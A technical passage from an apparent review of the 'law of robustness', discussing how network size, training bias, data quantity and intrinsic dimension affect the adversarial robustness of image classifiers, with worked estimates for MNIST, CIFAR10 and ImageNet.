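An attacker usually starts from an image outside the training set. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) adversarially trained a network that fitted the CIFAR10 training images completely, even under attack. It classified about 87% of new images correctly without an attack and about 47% with one.

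Neither smoothness nor safe zones around the training points would be enough to close such a gap. Smoothness limits how quickly a function's output changes, but a smooth function can still often be wrong. A constant function has L = 0 and gets half the answers wrong when the classes are equally common. The sum of bumps described earlier fits every training label with L = 2, yet it outputs zero at almost every new input. A model that smoothly fits a mislabelled training image gives the same wrong answer to correctly labelled images close by.

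Li and colleagues show that about nd nonzero weights are enough for robustness on the training points, but that for some data the number needed for robustness on new inputs grows exponentially with d. This can happen even if a hyperplane separates the two classes perfectly.

The example starts with a grid of points on a flat surface through the middle of a d-dimensional cube. Each point then moves very slightly up or down and is labelled by the direction of the move. The surface still classifies every point correctly, but an attacker can push any point back across it. A robust classifier therefore needs a boundary that bends below every point labelled "up" and above every point labelled "down", so it must give the right label at each original grid point. Since the ups and downs can follow any pattern, a family of networks that can handle every pattern must be able to label the grid points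 in every possible way. The largest number of points that a family can label in every possible way is its VC dimension, which for a ReLU network is at most a fixed power of the number of parameters. With five grid positions in each direction and d = 784, there are about 10^547 points. The proved minimum is about 10^91 parameters, ignoring constants, and it applies even if the network may fail on a small fixed share of the points.

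This result concerns the hardest pattern, which is essentially random. No learner could discover such a pattern without seeing a large share of the points, so even a large enough network would fail for lack of data. Images of digits presumably follow much simpler rules, since people, whose brains have far fewer than 10^91 connections, recognize digits despite small changes.

Li and colleagues present the result as a reply to Yang and others, who argued in 2020 that images from different classes are well separated in real datasets, often by much more than the size of a typical attack. A smooth and perfectly robust classifier therefore exists, such as one that compares an input's distance to each class. Yang and others concluded that robustness is not inherently hard to achieve and that training methods are the problem. Li and colleagues object that such a classifier may be too complicated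 for any network of reasonable size. They conjecture that this, rather than a flaw in existing algorithms, explains why robust accuracy falls so much on new images.

Their evidence for real images is weak. They show upper and lower bounds that are exponential in k instead of d on the size needed when the inputs lie on a k-dimensional surface. They cite work that reduces MNIST to nearly 10 dimensions. But for k = 10, d = 784 and classes that differ by at least 0.2 in some pixel, their lower bound is less than one parameter. The conjecture may be right, but this theorem does not support it for MNIST.

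*Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability* (2025) gives a related explanation based on training. Robustly memorizing a dataset can be much harder than memorizing it, so a network that minimizes ordinary training error tends to use simple, easy-to-fit features rather than more complicated, robust ones. The paper's theorem implies that robust accuracy on new data may be low if the altered data are harder to fit than the originals.

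Sometimes too little data, rather than too few parameters, prevents robustness. Schmidt and colleagues analyse two classes of images that are normally distributed around opposite centres. In each pixel, the centres are typically about 1 above or below zero, and the noise is a small constant times d^(1/4), where d is the number of pixels. A single labelled example is enough to classify new images with 99% accuracy. The classifier uses the example's pixel values as weights. Each pixel carries little information, but the weighted sum over all of them is reliable.

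These weights are mostly noise, however, which an attacker can exploit. Shifting every pixel by a small amount a, against the sign of its weight, changes the score by a times the sum of the weights' sizes. When d is large, this change outweighs the difference between the classes. Averaging n examples divides the noise in the weights by √n, and the attack stops working once n is of order a²√d. Schmidt and colleagues prove that no learning algorithm can reduce this number by more than a factor of order log d, whatever kind of model it uses. So for attacks of a fixed size, robustness takes about √d times as much data as ordinary accuracy.

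In such a case, adding parameters cannot make up for missing examples. If robustness on new data takes √d times as many examples, and the model also fits their noise smoothly, the number of parameters the law requires, nd, also grows by a factor of √d.

The need for more data depends on the kind of image. In a second example, Schmidt and colleagues make every pixel either black or white, and each pixel matches the pattern for its class slightly more than half the time. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to resist attack. But rounding each pixel to black or white before classifying the image removes any small change an attacker makes, and a single example is then enough. Most MNIST pixels are nearly black or nearly white, which may help explain why researchers have had so much more success with robustness on MNIST than on CIFAR10.

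The extra examples do not all need labels. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019) split the error under attack into one part for accuracy and another for how often an attack changes the answer. Unlabelled images are enough to reduce the second part. But in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) prove for similar models that more data can make adversarially trained classifiers fall further behind standard ones on unaltered inputs.

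These results concern robust error on new data, while the law of robustness concerns training error and L. Bubeck and Sellke call the relation between the three a "fantastic open problem". To compare their theorem with experiments, they assume that a model with low robust error on new data also has low training error and a small L. This assumption is a reasonable rough guide, but it may not hold, because L also depends on how steep the model is far from any real image.

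More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, prove part of a connection. If a model has a mean squared error of E on the training data, an attack that moves inputs by up to r can raise it to at most (√E + Lr)². On new data, the error under attack is at least σ², because no model can predict the noise in new labels. The error under attack is therefore higher on new data than on the training data by at least

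σ² − (√E + Lr)².

In the earlier example with σ² = 0.36, a model with E = 0.2 and L = 1 under attacks of size r = 0.1 has an error of at most 0.30 on the training data and at least 0.36 on new data. A smooth model that has fitted some of the noise will therefore look more robust on the training data than it is on new data. Once Lr exceeds about 0.15, the formula no longer guarantees this gap, since a steep model's error under attack may be high on the training data too.

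More and colleagues then use this gap to derive lower bounds on L. For all functions with a given Lipschitz constant, the bound is of order n^(1/d), the same as Wu and colleagues found for bounded inputs. For only those functions whose error under attack is small, the bound also depends on the size of the attack. But for the model in this example, this bound applies only if n^(1/d) is more than 12.5 times an unspecified constant. Even if that constant were 1, n would have to exceed 90 billion in 10 dimensions and 10^1,096 in 1,000 dimensions.

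Neither bound includes the number of parameters. More and colleagues point out that it would appear only with a further assumption about the data, such as isoperimetry. Their theorems therefore connect overfitting, steepness and robust error, but do not imply that a larger model will be more robust on new data.

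## Whether training finds the smooth solutions that size permits

The bump functions described earlier show that nd parameters are enough to fit random data smoothly, but they are constructed from a formula, while a real network is fitted by training. A large network has infinitely many exact fits, some smooth and some steep. A training algorithm's tendency to reach one kind of fit rather than another is called its implicit bias.

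### Two simplified networks

Training a full network is very hard to describe mathematically, so *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness* (Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli, 2023) analyses two simplified versions of a two-layer network.

In a random-feature model, the first layer has random weights that never change. Training adjusts only the output weights, one for each of the k units, so p = k.

In a neural tangent kernel model, training adjusts the first layer instead. The model is a linear approximation to a network near its starting weights, so for a given input, changing a weight by a given amount always has the same effect on the output. With 2k units, p = 2kd. A real network behaves like this if its starting weights are scaled so that training barely moves them, which researchers call lazy training.

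In both models, the output depends linearly on the trained parameters. Gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that lowers the error fastest, therefore reaches the exact fit closest to the starting parameters. Bombari and colleagues work out how steep this fit is at a new input from the same source as the training data. They multiply the length of the gradient with respect to the input by the length of the input, so the result does not depend on the input's units. For an input of length 1, this is the slope there.

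For the random-feature model, this slope is at least of order n^(1/6), however many units the model has. With n = 10,000, that is about 4.6, ignoring constants. The law's lower bound, √(nd/p), falls towards zero as p grows, so this model can have as many parameters as the law requires for smoothness and still not be smooth.

Bombari and colleagues assume that the tangent kernel model has an even activation function, one with the same value at t and −t, such as t². If the model also has at least about as many units as training points, its slope is at most of order √(nd/p), up to a logarithmic factor. It therefore becomes smooth once p reaches about nd, the number of parameters the law requires.

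Both theorems assume isoperimetry and limit the size of the dataset. The random-features theorem requires noisy labels and n below about d^(3/2), ignoring logarithms. The tangent-kernel theorem allows at most about d units. Since a smooth fit needs at least as many units as training points, this theorem guarantees a smooth fit only for n up to about d. MNIST, with 60,000 images in 784 dimensions, exceeds both limits.

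### The linear part of a fit

The two theorems assume different activation functions. The negative result for random features requires an activation function whose average slope is not zero, such as a smoothed version of ReLU. It therefore does not cover even activation functions, whose average slope is zero.

Bombari and colleagues tested both models on 400 to 1,600 random points in 1,000 dimensions. In both, as they added parameters, the slope at new inputs levelled off with tanh, an S-shaped activation function, but kept falling with t². In the tangent kernel model, the level for tanh was about ten times the value for t². The difference was still visible with images from two classes of MNIST and of CIFAR10.

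A rough calculation shows why. A unit with a nonzero average slope behaves partly like a straight line, so the fitted model has a linear part. At a new input z, each training point xᵢ contributes a term proportional to yᵢ × (xᵢ · z), where xᵢ · z is the inner product. The gradient of this term is yᵢxᵢ, wherever z is. The gradients add up to the vector

y₁x₁ + y₂x₂ + … + yₙxₙ.

Random points in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so the length of this vector is about √n. With 400 points in 1,000 dimensions, ignoring constants, the linear part has a slope of about 20 everywhere. Adding units does not remove the linear part, because a wider random layer only gets closer to the average over all possible units, which has the same linear part.

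With an even activation function, the leading terms are instead proportional to yᵢ × (xᵢ · z)². The gradient of such a term is proportional to xᵢ · z, which is typically about 0.03 in 1,000 dimensions. The total slope is then about 1.3 rather than 20.

When n is larger than d, the linear part averages out some of the noise. The estimates in the proof then give a slope of order d/√n, which doesn't depend on the number of units. This slope is at least n^(1/6) as long as n is below d^(3/2), which explains the exponent in the theorem.

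The positive result has limits. On a sphere, for example, a function with a slope of about 1 at typical inputs has nearly the same output at almost all of them. The smooth tangent kernel model therefore fits labels of +1 and −1 at the training points but gives nearly the same output at almost all new inputs, much like the bump functions. An even activation function also makes the model give the same output at z and −z, so it could never learn whether a point is above or below the equator. The theorem concerns typical new inputs, so it does not limit L, the slope at the steepest point. Bombari and colleagues say that the theorem settles an earlier conjecture about how smooth two-layer networks can be, but for a slightly different measure of robustness.

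The starting weights also affect how smooth the trained network is. Bombari and colleagues choose them so that the network's output is zero everywhere before training, and they cite work showing that lazy training can't produce a robust model otherwise. Lazy training adds a correction to the starting function, so any steepness in that function tends to remain.

Zhu and others have studied how width, depth and initialization (the choice of starting weights) together affect robustness, partly in the tangent kernel setting. But Bombari and colleagues point out that Zhu and others measure robustness by the average response to a random change in the input. In 1,000 dimensions, a random change typically has only about 3% of the effect of an equally large change along the gradient, so a network can do well on this measure and still be easy to attack.

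### Small weights can make a network fragile

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, study two-layer ReLU networks without the linear approximation. They assume gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, and a standard classification loss such as log(1 + exp(−y × f(x))).

This loss keeps falling as the scores grow, so training keeps enlarging the weights forever, but the proportions between them settle. Lyu and Li, and Ji and Telgarsky, had already described the result. If we rescale the trained weights so that the smallest value of y × f(x) over the training points is 1, they satisfy the first-order conditions for having the smallest sum of squares among weights that keep y × f(x) at least 1 at every training point, though they may not be the true minimum.

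Small weights help make a linear classifier robust. If the score w · x has an absolute value of at least 1 at every training point, each point is at least 1/‖w‖ from the decision boundary, so the smallest weights give the largest guaranteed distance. *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2024) cites work by Faghri and others that identifies conditions under which ordinary training produces the most robust classifier possible.

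In a two-layer network, small weights can have the opposite effect. Vardi and colleagues give an example that, with inputs scaled to length 1, works as follows. There are 1,000 training points in 1,000 dimensions. Point i has a 1 in coordinate i and zeros elsewhere. The first 500 points have the label +1 and the others −1. Two networks, each with one unit per point, fit these data:

- In the first, unit i outputs ReLU(2uᵢ − 1), where uᵢ is coordinate i of the input.
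- In the second, unit i outputs ReLU(uᵢ).

Each network multiplies the output of every unit by the label of its point and adds up the results, so both give exactly +1 or −1 at every training point. The second network has smaller weights and no offsets, so it is better by the criterion that guides training. But at the first training point, adding 0.004 to each of the last 500 coordinates moves the input by only 0.09 and lowers the second network's output by 500 × 0.004 = 2, from 1 to −1. In the first network, a unit stays off until its coordinate exceeds ½, so no change smaller than 0.5 can flip the answer. Both networks have about a million parameters, which is nd here, so size does not explain the difference.

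The general theorem uses the same vector y₁x₁ + … + yₙxₙ that makes the random-feature model steep. If the training points are nearly perpendicular and both labels are reasonably common, moving any training point along this vector, against its label, by a distance of order 1/√n changes the trained network's answer. In a robust network with one unit per point, the distance needed to change the answer would not shrink as n grows. The theorem holds for any width and any starting weights, provided that training fits all the points.

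It covers only small datasets. For exactly perpendicular points, n can be up to about d/3. Random points are not quite perpendicular, so their limit is about √d/log d, which is a handful of points in 1,000 dimensions.

Experiments by Vardi and colleagues suggest that the effect extends much further. They trained networks with 1,000 units on random points with random labels, in up to 1,000 dimensions and with n as large as d^1.5 (about 32,000 points when d = 1,000). A single small change, added or subtracted as needed, flipped the classification of every point whose score was within 10% of the smallest. Such points made up at least 92% of the larger datasets.

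They also varied the width from 100 to 8,000 units, with n equal to d, and the change needed stayed about the same size. In 1,000 dimensions, those widths correspond to about 0.1 and 8 times nd parameters. The networks therefore grew past the size that the law requires for a smooth fit without becoming noticeably more robust. They trained the networks for unusually long, until the loss was below 10^−30, because the theorem describes the limit of endless training.

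### Clustered data and a different activation function

Vardi and colleagues considered attacks on training points. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extended the result to new inputs and larger datasets. The data form K clusters in d dimensions, with nearly perpendicular centres, and all points in a cluster share a label. The theorem requires at least K × (log d)² training examples, or about 85 per cluster when d is 10,000, so every cluster is almost certainly represented.

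They prove that gradient flow, once it fits the training data, leads to a network that classifies nearly all new inputs correctly. But a single change to the inputs can flip nearly all of these answers. The change points along the sum of the cluster centres, each multiplied by its label, and its size is of order 1/√K for inputs of length about 1. A network with one unit per cluster would withstand any change of size up to 1/8. Classifying each new input by its nearest training example would also be robust if the clusters are tight, so the data do not cause the fragility.

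The labels in this example have almost no noise, so the law of robustness does not require a large network. K units are enough for a robust classifier, but training gives a fragile one at every width. Frei and colleagues contrast their result with Bubeck and Sellke's, noting that implicit bias can prevent training from reaching a robust solution even when the network is large enough.

The theorem applies only when the clusters are very distinct. In 10,000 dimensions, its conditions allow at most 26 clusters, even if the centres are perpendicular and each cluster's radius is 1% of its distance from the origin. If the radius equals that distance, ten clusters need tens of millions of dimensions. The theorem shows how training can cause fragility, but photographs are unlikely to meet its conditions, so it does not establish that this happens in real image classifiers.

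In *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, Min and Vidal (2024) replied that a different activation function could reverse the bias. They argue that, in nearly the same setting, ordinary ReLU units learn only the average direction of each class. Such a network classifies well but fails against changes slightly larger than 1/√K. They propose raising the ReLU's output to a power, such as 3, and dividing by a power of the weights' length so that the network still scales in the usual way. A unit then responds far less to inputs that are only loosely aligned with its weights. If the cosine of the angle between them is 0.1, an ordinary unit of length 1 outputs 0.1 and a cubed one outputs 0.001. This favors solutions in which each unit specializes in one cluster.

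For 100 clusters, an input change of about 0.1 is enough to make the ordinary network fail, while a network with specialized units withstands changes of up to about 0.71. No classifier could do much better, because that is half the distance between two cluster centres.

Min and Vidal prove these figures for networks they construct by hand. They conjecture that training reaches such networks, and support this with a partial analysis and experiments. The conjecture assumes tight clusters, plenty of data, a wide network and very small starting weights. In their tests on real datasets, shallow networks with the new activation function were much more robust than those with ReLU. Their function, like the even activation functions of Bombari and colleagues, weakens a unit's response to inputs that are nearly perpendicular to its weights. In both cases, robustness depends on the choice of activation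 function, which the parameter count does not capture.

Adversarial training changes the objective, so the implicit bias of ordinary training may not carry over. But theory does not guarantee that extra parameters help in adversarial training either. Bombari and colleagues cite studies of adversarially trained linear models in which overparameterization increases error on new data under attack. Hassani and Javanmard found in *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training* that extra width can also increase this error in random-feature models. These models cannot learn new features as they grow, so the results may not apply to the large adversarially trained image classifiers discussed later.

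### How steep trained networks are

Measurements on ordinary networks are more encouraging. Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, estimated lower and upper bounds on L. The lower bound is the largest gradient at any training image. For networks with several outputs, the size of the gradient is the largest change in the whole list of outputs per unit of change in the input. The upper bound is the product of the layers' norms, as in the calculation for AlexNet.

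They trained convolutional networks of increasing width on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Both bounds rose until the network was just large enough to fit the training data, and then fell as it grew wider. The error on new images followed the same double-descent pattern. Results were similar for fully connected networks, vision transformers, and other image datasets.

For ResNet50, a standard image classifier, trained on the large ImageNet collection, the two bounds differed by about 40 orders of magnitude. To find out which bound was closer to the true value, Khromov and Singh trained a small network on points in a square, where they could check a million positions. The largest slope they found was 144, much closer to the lower bound of 136 than to the upper bound of 389. They could not search so thoroughly in high dimensions, so they took the 1,000 ImageNet images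 at which a ResNet18 was steepest and blended them into a million new inputs. The slopes at these blends were higher than at the original images, but by less than a factor of two.

The lower bound is therefore probably a good guide to the steepest slopes near real images, which matter most for attacks. It is less reliable as an estimate of L over the whole input space, because a million blends could miss a rare steep spot elsewhere. Calculating even the lower bound once for all 1.2 million ImageNet images would take almost as much compute as training the network, so Khromov and Singh used samples of up to 200,000.

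The length of training also affects L. During training, the lower bound grew 63-fold in a fully connected network of width 256 and 40-fold in one of width 65,536. Part of such growth could come from larger scores, which keep lowering cross-entropy after every answer is correct and raise L without changing any answer. But Khromov and Singh also found the rise and fall with width when they trained with squared error, which penalizes scores that overshoot the labels, so changing scores are unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

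Their experiment with shuffled labels is closest to the setting of the law. They trained networks of many widths on CIFAR10 with 0% to 100% of the labels shuffled. At each noise level, L rose and then fell as width increased, and the largest networks fitted random labels more smoothly than smaller ones did. At a fixed width, L rose with noise until there was more noise than the network could memorize, and then fell. This makes sense because a network that can neither predict nor memorize the labels does best by outputting their average everywhere, which is perfectly smooth.

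These results agree with the law, whose lower bound on L also falls as p grows. But the law would allow L to stay high at every width, so the fall in L suggests that ordinary training achieves some of the smoothness that extra parameters make possible.

In *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent*, Gamba, Azizpour and Björkman (2023) found the same rise and fall in convolutional networks, ResNets and vision transformers, with up to 20% of the training labels randomly changed. They trained the networks without weight decay (a penalty on large weights) or similar aids, so these cannot explain the smoother fits. Their main estimate is the root-mean-square gradient over the training points. Since an average cannot exceed the maximum, this is a lower bound on L, but it can miss a few very steep regions. It is still far more informative than an average over random inputs,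 which can be close to zero even in a network that is steep at every training point.

Gamba and colleagues also suggest a reason for the pattern. The first layer multiplies its weights by the input, so changing the weights has much the same effect as changing the input. If g is the gradient with respect to the first layer's result and W is the matrix of its weights, the gradient with respect to W has length ‖g‖ × ‖x‖, while the gradient with respect to x has length at most ‖W‖ × ‖g‖. Therefore

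slope with respect to the input ≤ (‖W‖/‖x‖) × slope with respect to the weights.

A network whose output changes little when its weights change must then be fairly smooth in its inputs, unless W is large. Gamba and colleagues connect this to the curvature of the training loss, which measures how quickly the loss rises as the weights move away from their trained values. In their experiments, curvature peaked near the size at which networks could just fit the data and fell in wider ones, as the slopes did. This is a plausible link between width and smoothness, but the inequality gives only an upper limit, and curvature and steepness could fall together for some other reason.

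### Distance to the decision boundary in wider networks

Because L changes with the scale of a network's scores, von Berg and colleagues instead measured the average distance from test images to the decision boundary. They trained fully connected networks with four or eight hidden layers, 128 to 2,048 units wide, on MNIST and CIFAR10 until each network classified at least 99% of the training images correctly. The distance grew with width and then levelled off. Convolutional networks on CIFAR10 showed a similar trend, as did MNIST networks whose units output only 0 or 1, even though their scores jump and so have no finite L.

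The one exception was eight-layer networks on MNIST, where the distance first fell as width increased. The narrow networks needed up to seven passes through the training data to reach 99% accuracy, and the widest needed only two, so the narrow ones had more time to increase the gap between their scores. When the researchers gave every network seven passes, the distance grew with width throughout. Stopping all networks at the same accuracy had therefore hidden some of the benefit of width.

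Nobody can compute the exact distance for networks of this size in reasonable time, so von Berg and colleagues estimated it with several standard attacks. For each image, they recorded the smallest change that worked, or 2 if none up to that size did. They describe the results as conservative lower bounds, but this holds only for images where every attack failed and the real distance is above 2. When an attack succeeds, the estimate is an upper bound, because the boundary may be closer. An average over both kinds of image could be too high or too low. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time, and the failures were mostly in the largest networks. The cap at 2 may therefore have contributed to the levelling off, while the growth could have been exaggerated if the attacks worked less well on wide networks.

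A second measure, the average gap between scores divided by an estimate of L, also rose with width. Because this measure does not depend on attacks, the attacks are less likely to have produced the whole trend.

Von Berg and colleagues explain the levelling off by noting that even for the best possible classifier, the average distance from inputs to the decision boundary is limited. Any greater distance would reduce accuracy. This explanation is hard to confirm on CIFAR10, where their fully connected networks classified only about half of the test images correctly, though they argue that such networks may still be close to the best that their design allows.

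The limit in the paper's theorem is unlikely to be why the distance stopped growing. It allows the distance to grow in proportion to √p, or about fivefold as the width of the eight-layer networks on CIFAR10 increases from 256 to 2,048. The widest of these has about 36 million parameters, less than a quarter of nd. If the number of parameters had been limiting the distance, the distance should have kept growing over this range.

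Width helped in these experiments but not in those of Vardi and colleagues, who used two-layer networks, random points and extremely long training. Von Berg and colleagues used deeper networks, real images and much shorter training, and any of these differences could matter. Von Berg and colleagues cite research from 2025 suggesting that gradient descent favours classifiers with few separate decision regions, which would tend to keep inputs further from a boundary. They leave open whether training generally favours larger distances.

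## How large a robust image classifier would have to be

If a smooth fit takes about nd parameters, a robust classifier needs at least about as many parameters as the number of training images times their effective dimension. Bubeck and Sellke made this estimate for MNIST and ImageNet. They call it highly speculative, and it leaves out constants and logarithmic factors.

### Handwritten digits

Mądry and colleagues ran an experiment that can be compared with the MNIST estimate. They started with a small convolutional network that had two filters in the first layer, four in the second and 64 units in a third, fully connected layer. They then kept doubling all three numbers. Each doubling multiplies the parameter count by about four, because nearly all the parameters connect the second layer to the third. The attacks on these networks could change every pixel by up to 0.3, on a scale from 0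 to 1.

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness vs. Model Compression, or Both?*, trained networks of the same sizes and published exact figures. The parameter counts below follow from the layer sizes.

| Parameters | Ordinary training, no attack | Ordinary training, under attack | Adversarial training, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13,500 | 98.3% | 0% | 11.4% |
| 52,500 | 98.7% | 0% | 11.4% |
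| 207,000 | 99.1% | 0% | 91.4% |
| 822,000 | 99.2% | 0% | 93.5% |
| 3.3 million | 99.3% | 0% | 94.7% |

With ordinary training, extra parameters gave no protection against attacks. With adversarial training, the two smallest networks labeled every image a 1, so their accuracy was 11.4%, the share of 1s among the test digits. Mądry and colleagues explain that a network with too little capacity loses accuracy on ordinary images when it is trained to resist attacks. Robust accuracy jumps at about 200,000 parameters, then rises slowly to about 95% at 3 million.

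For an effective dimension between 15 and 150, nd is between 900,000 and 9 million. Bubeck and Sellke compare this with the 200,000 to 3 million parameters at which the networks became robust. They conclude that the law, though far from perfect, predicts the size much better than the classical rule that p should be about n. But n is 60,000 here, so the jump at 200,000 parameters is about 3 times the classical prediction and less than a quarter of the law's lowest prediction. The law does better only if "robust" means 95% accuracy under attack rather than 91%.

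Much smaller networks can also be robust. Ye and colleagues adversarially trained the network with 822,000 parameters while removing whole filters, until about 13,500 parameters remained. The pruned network classified 92.2% of test images correctly under attack. Networks of that size almost never learned anything when trained from scratch, even with ten attempts at each of seven ways of choosing the starting weights. The jump at 200,000 parameters therefore shows where adversarial training starts to work reliably, not how many parameters a robust network needs.

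### ImageNet

The full ImageNet collection has about 14 million images, each with roughly 200,000 pixel values. Bubeck and Sellke assume that the effective dimension is a couple of orders of magnitude smaller than the number of pixel values, and estimate that a robust model would need 10 to 100 billion parameters, which corresponds to an effective dimension of about 700 to 7,000. The networks that researchers had trained robustly on ImageNet by then had 100 million to 1 billion parameters. Bubeck and Sellke therefore raise the "tantalizing possibility" that robust models for ImageNet did not yet exist simply because networks were too small.

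They also cite experiments in which larger networks improved robustness more than ordinary accuracy. For example, Xie and Yuille adversarially trained ResNets of increasing depth on ImageNet (*Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, 2019). Going from 152 to 338 layers raised accuracy under attack by 2.4 percentage points, but raised the ordinary accuracy of normally trained networks by only 0.5 points. Accuracy under attack was still rising at 638 layers.

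But a change in the training procedure mattered far more than depth. When Xie and Yuille stopped mixing unaltered images into the training of the 152-layer network, its accuracy under attack rose from 20.9% to 39.2%. They attributed the difference to batch normalization, a step that rescales a network's internal signals using averages over a group of images. Altered and unaltered images have different averages, so mixing them gives a poor estimate for both. A network may therefore be fragile because of how it was trained, even if it is large enough.

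The estimate also uses the wrong number of training images, n, for these networks. Xie and Yuille trained on the standard 1,000-category version of ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million images. With the same effective dimensions, nd is between 0.9 and 9 billion, so the largest robust networks of the time already had about as many parameters as the low end of that range.

### Counting the directions in which images vary

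The effective dimension matters even more than n, but the figure of 700 to 7,000 is a guess. Bubeck and Sellke cite two studies that estimate the dimension from the distances between neighbouring images. In d dimensions, the number of points within a distance r grows like r^d. When d is large, most points in a small ball are therefore close to its edge, so an image's nearest neighbours are all almost equally far away.

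*Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (Facco, d'Errico and colleagues, 2017) estimates the intrinsic dimension d using only the distances from each image to its two nearest neighbours. If points are spread evenly around an image, the chance that the second neighbour is more than μ times as far away as the first is μ^(−d). The second neighbour is therefore more than 10% further away in 83% of cases in 2 dimensions, but in only 2% of cases in 40 dimensions. Fitting the formula to the observed ratios gives an estimate of d.

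The estimated effective dimension depends on the scale. Suppose points lie on a flat sheet, with a little noise in 20 other directions. In a small sample, neighbours are far apart compared with the noise, and the estimate is 2. In a larger sample, neighbours are closer together, so the noise makes up more of the distance between them and the estimate rises. Facco and colleagues therefore repeat the calculation on samples of different sizes and look for a range where the estimate is steady. For handwritten digits, they found a steady estimate of 13.4 in samples of 300 to 500 images, but they used only 1,032 images, all of the digit 2.

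In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021) estimate d from the distances between an image and up to 20 of its nearest neighbours. They divide the distance to the furthest of these neighbours by the distance to each nearer one, then average the logarithms of the ratios. The estimate is 1 divided by that average, so an average of 0.025 means 40 dimensions. Depending on the number of neighbours, they found 7 to 13 dimensions for MNIST, 13 to 26 for CIFAR10 and 26 to 43 for ImageNet.

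Bubeck and Sellke mention the ImageNet figure, rounded to 40, but do not use it in their estimate. With 14 million images, it gives an nd of only 560 million. Robust networks had already reached that size in 2021, so by this figure they were not too small.

However, the true dimension could be much higher than 40. Pope and colleagues tested their method on artificial pictures of dogs from an image generator with 128 adjustable inputs. The number of inputs they allowed to vary set an upper limit on the dimension. With 16 free inputs, the estimates ran from 10 to 19. With 64, they never exceeded about 32, and they were no higher with all 128. The generator may not use all its inputs independently, which could explain the low estimates, but the method also gave a low figure in a second test. When the researchers added random noise in 2,560 directions to CIFAR10 images, the highest estimate was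 197. The method relies on close neighbours, which are extremely rare in high dimensions, so it underestimates high dimensions.

A newer method uses a diffusion model, an image generator that works by removing noise. If a picture is very slightly noisy, the model's correction points straight back towards the surface on which real images lie. Many such corrections around one image show how many directions lead off the surface, and the number of remaining directions is the surface's dimension. *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold* (2022) introduced the method and reports that it beats older estimators, especially in high dimensions. *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Radio Galaxy Zoo using Diffusion Models* (2025) gives the method's estimates for MNIST as 66 dimensions for the digit 1 and 152 for the digit 9. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the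 Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) reports a similar estimate for MNIST, and large differences between classes.

These figures are roughly ten times those of Pope and colleagues. Using them, nd for MNIST is 4 to 9 million, which is more than the number of parameters in the largest network in the experiment. If the ImageNet estimate is too low by the same factor, which nobody has shown, ImageNet's effective dimension is about 400.

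| Effective dimension of ImageNet | nd for 14 million images | nd for 1.28 million images |
|---|---|---|
| 40 (Pope and colleagues) | 560 million | 51 million |
| 400 (ten times higher) | 5.6 billion | 510 million |
| 700 (low end of Bubeck and Sellke's range) | 9.8 billion | 900 million |
| 7,000 (high end of their range) | 98 billion | 9 billion |
| 150,528 (every pixel value at 224 by 224) | 2.1 trillion | 190 billion |

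Depending on the row and column, the robust networks of 2021 were either several times larger than necessary or thousands of times too small.

The d in the theorem measures how strongly smooth functions concentrate, so a better count of directions would not be enough to determine it. Bubeck and Sellke point out that a d-dimensional surface shrunk to a radius r below 1 behaves as if it had d/r² dimensions. If images form clusters that each vary in 40 directions but are only a third as wide as the whole dataset, the relevant d is 360. A few directions with very large variance lower d instead. The rough calculation for CIFAR10 in an earlier section gave a d of about 3, below the 13 to 26 directions that Pope and colleagues counted.

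CIFAR10 allows a rough check of the approach. With 50,000 images and 13 to 26 dimensions, nd is about 1 million. Ye and colleagues adversarially trained five ResNets, each twice as wide as the last, with roughly 45,000 to 11 million parameters. Accuracy under attack rose from 34.4% to 42.5% with the first doubling and then by 2.0 to 2.5 points with each further one. The gains were not noticeably different near 1 million parameters. The unknown constants could put the threshold elsewhere, but these results don't show one.

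### What robust accuracy measures

The attacks in these experiments limit the change to each pixel, whereas the law uses straight-line distance. Changing all 784 pixels of a digit by 0.3 moves the image 0.3 × √784 = 8.4. Blanking out a typical digit moves the image only about 9, so no classifier could withstand every change of length 8.4. Mądry and colleagues note that changes about half as long can confuse a person.

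Their robust network for MNIST relies on a trick that works for small changes to each pixel. They found that it used only 3 of the 32 filters in its first layer, and that each of the three had a single nonzero weight. Such a filter compares each pixel with a threshold. Most MNIST pixels are nearly black or nearly white, so a change of 0.3 can't push them across a threshold halfway between. Making the output very steep near the threshold doesn't weaken this defence, so high robust accuracy in this experiment is compatible with a large L. The trick also needs very few parameters, which may be why the pruned network could be so small.

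*Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (2018) examined the same defence using several measures of distance and concluded that MNIST was "far from being solved" in terms of robustness. Bubeck and Sellke believe a version of their law holds for limits on how much each pixel can change, because isoperimetry is so common, but they have not proved one.

The estimate also leaves out the factor ε/σ. If 2% of the ±1 labels are wrong at random, roughly the noise that Bubeck and Sellke suggest for MNIST, an exact smooth fit needs only about 0.08nd parameters. The predicted range for MNIST then falls to 70,000–700,000 parameters. This range still includes the jump at 200,000, but it no longer includes the 3 million parameters at which robust accuracy reached 95%.

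Finally, the comparison relies on Bubeck and Sellke's assumption that high robust accuracy on new images implies a low training error and a small L. The threshold filters give reason to doubt that L is small, and the pruned network's training error may not be low enough. That network got 2.7% of unaltered test images wrong, about the same share that Bubeck and Sellke count as noise. It may therefore never have fitted its training data below the noise level, in which case the law sets no minimum size for it.

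### More images, more parameters?

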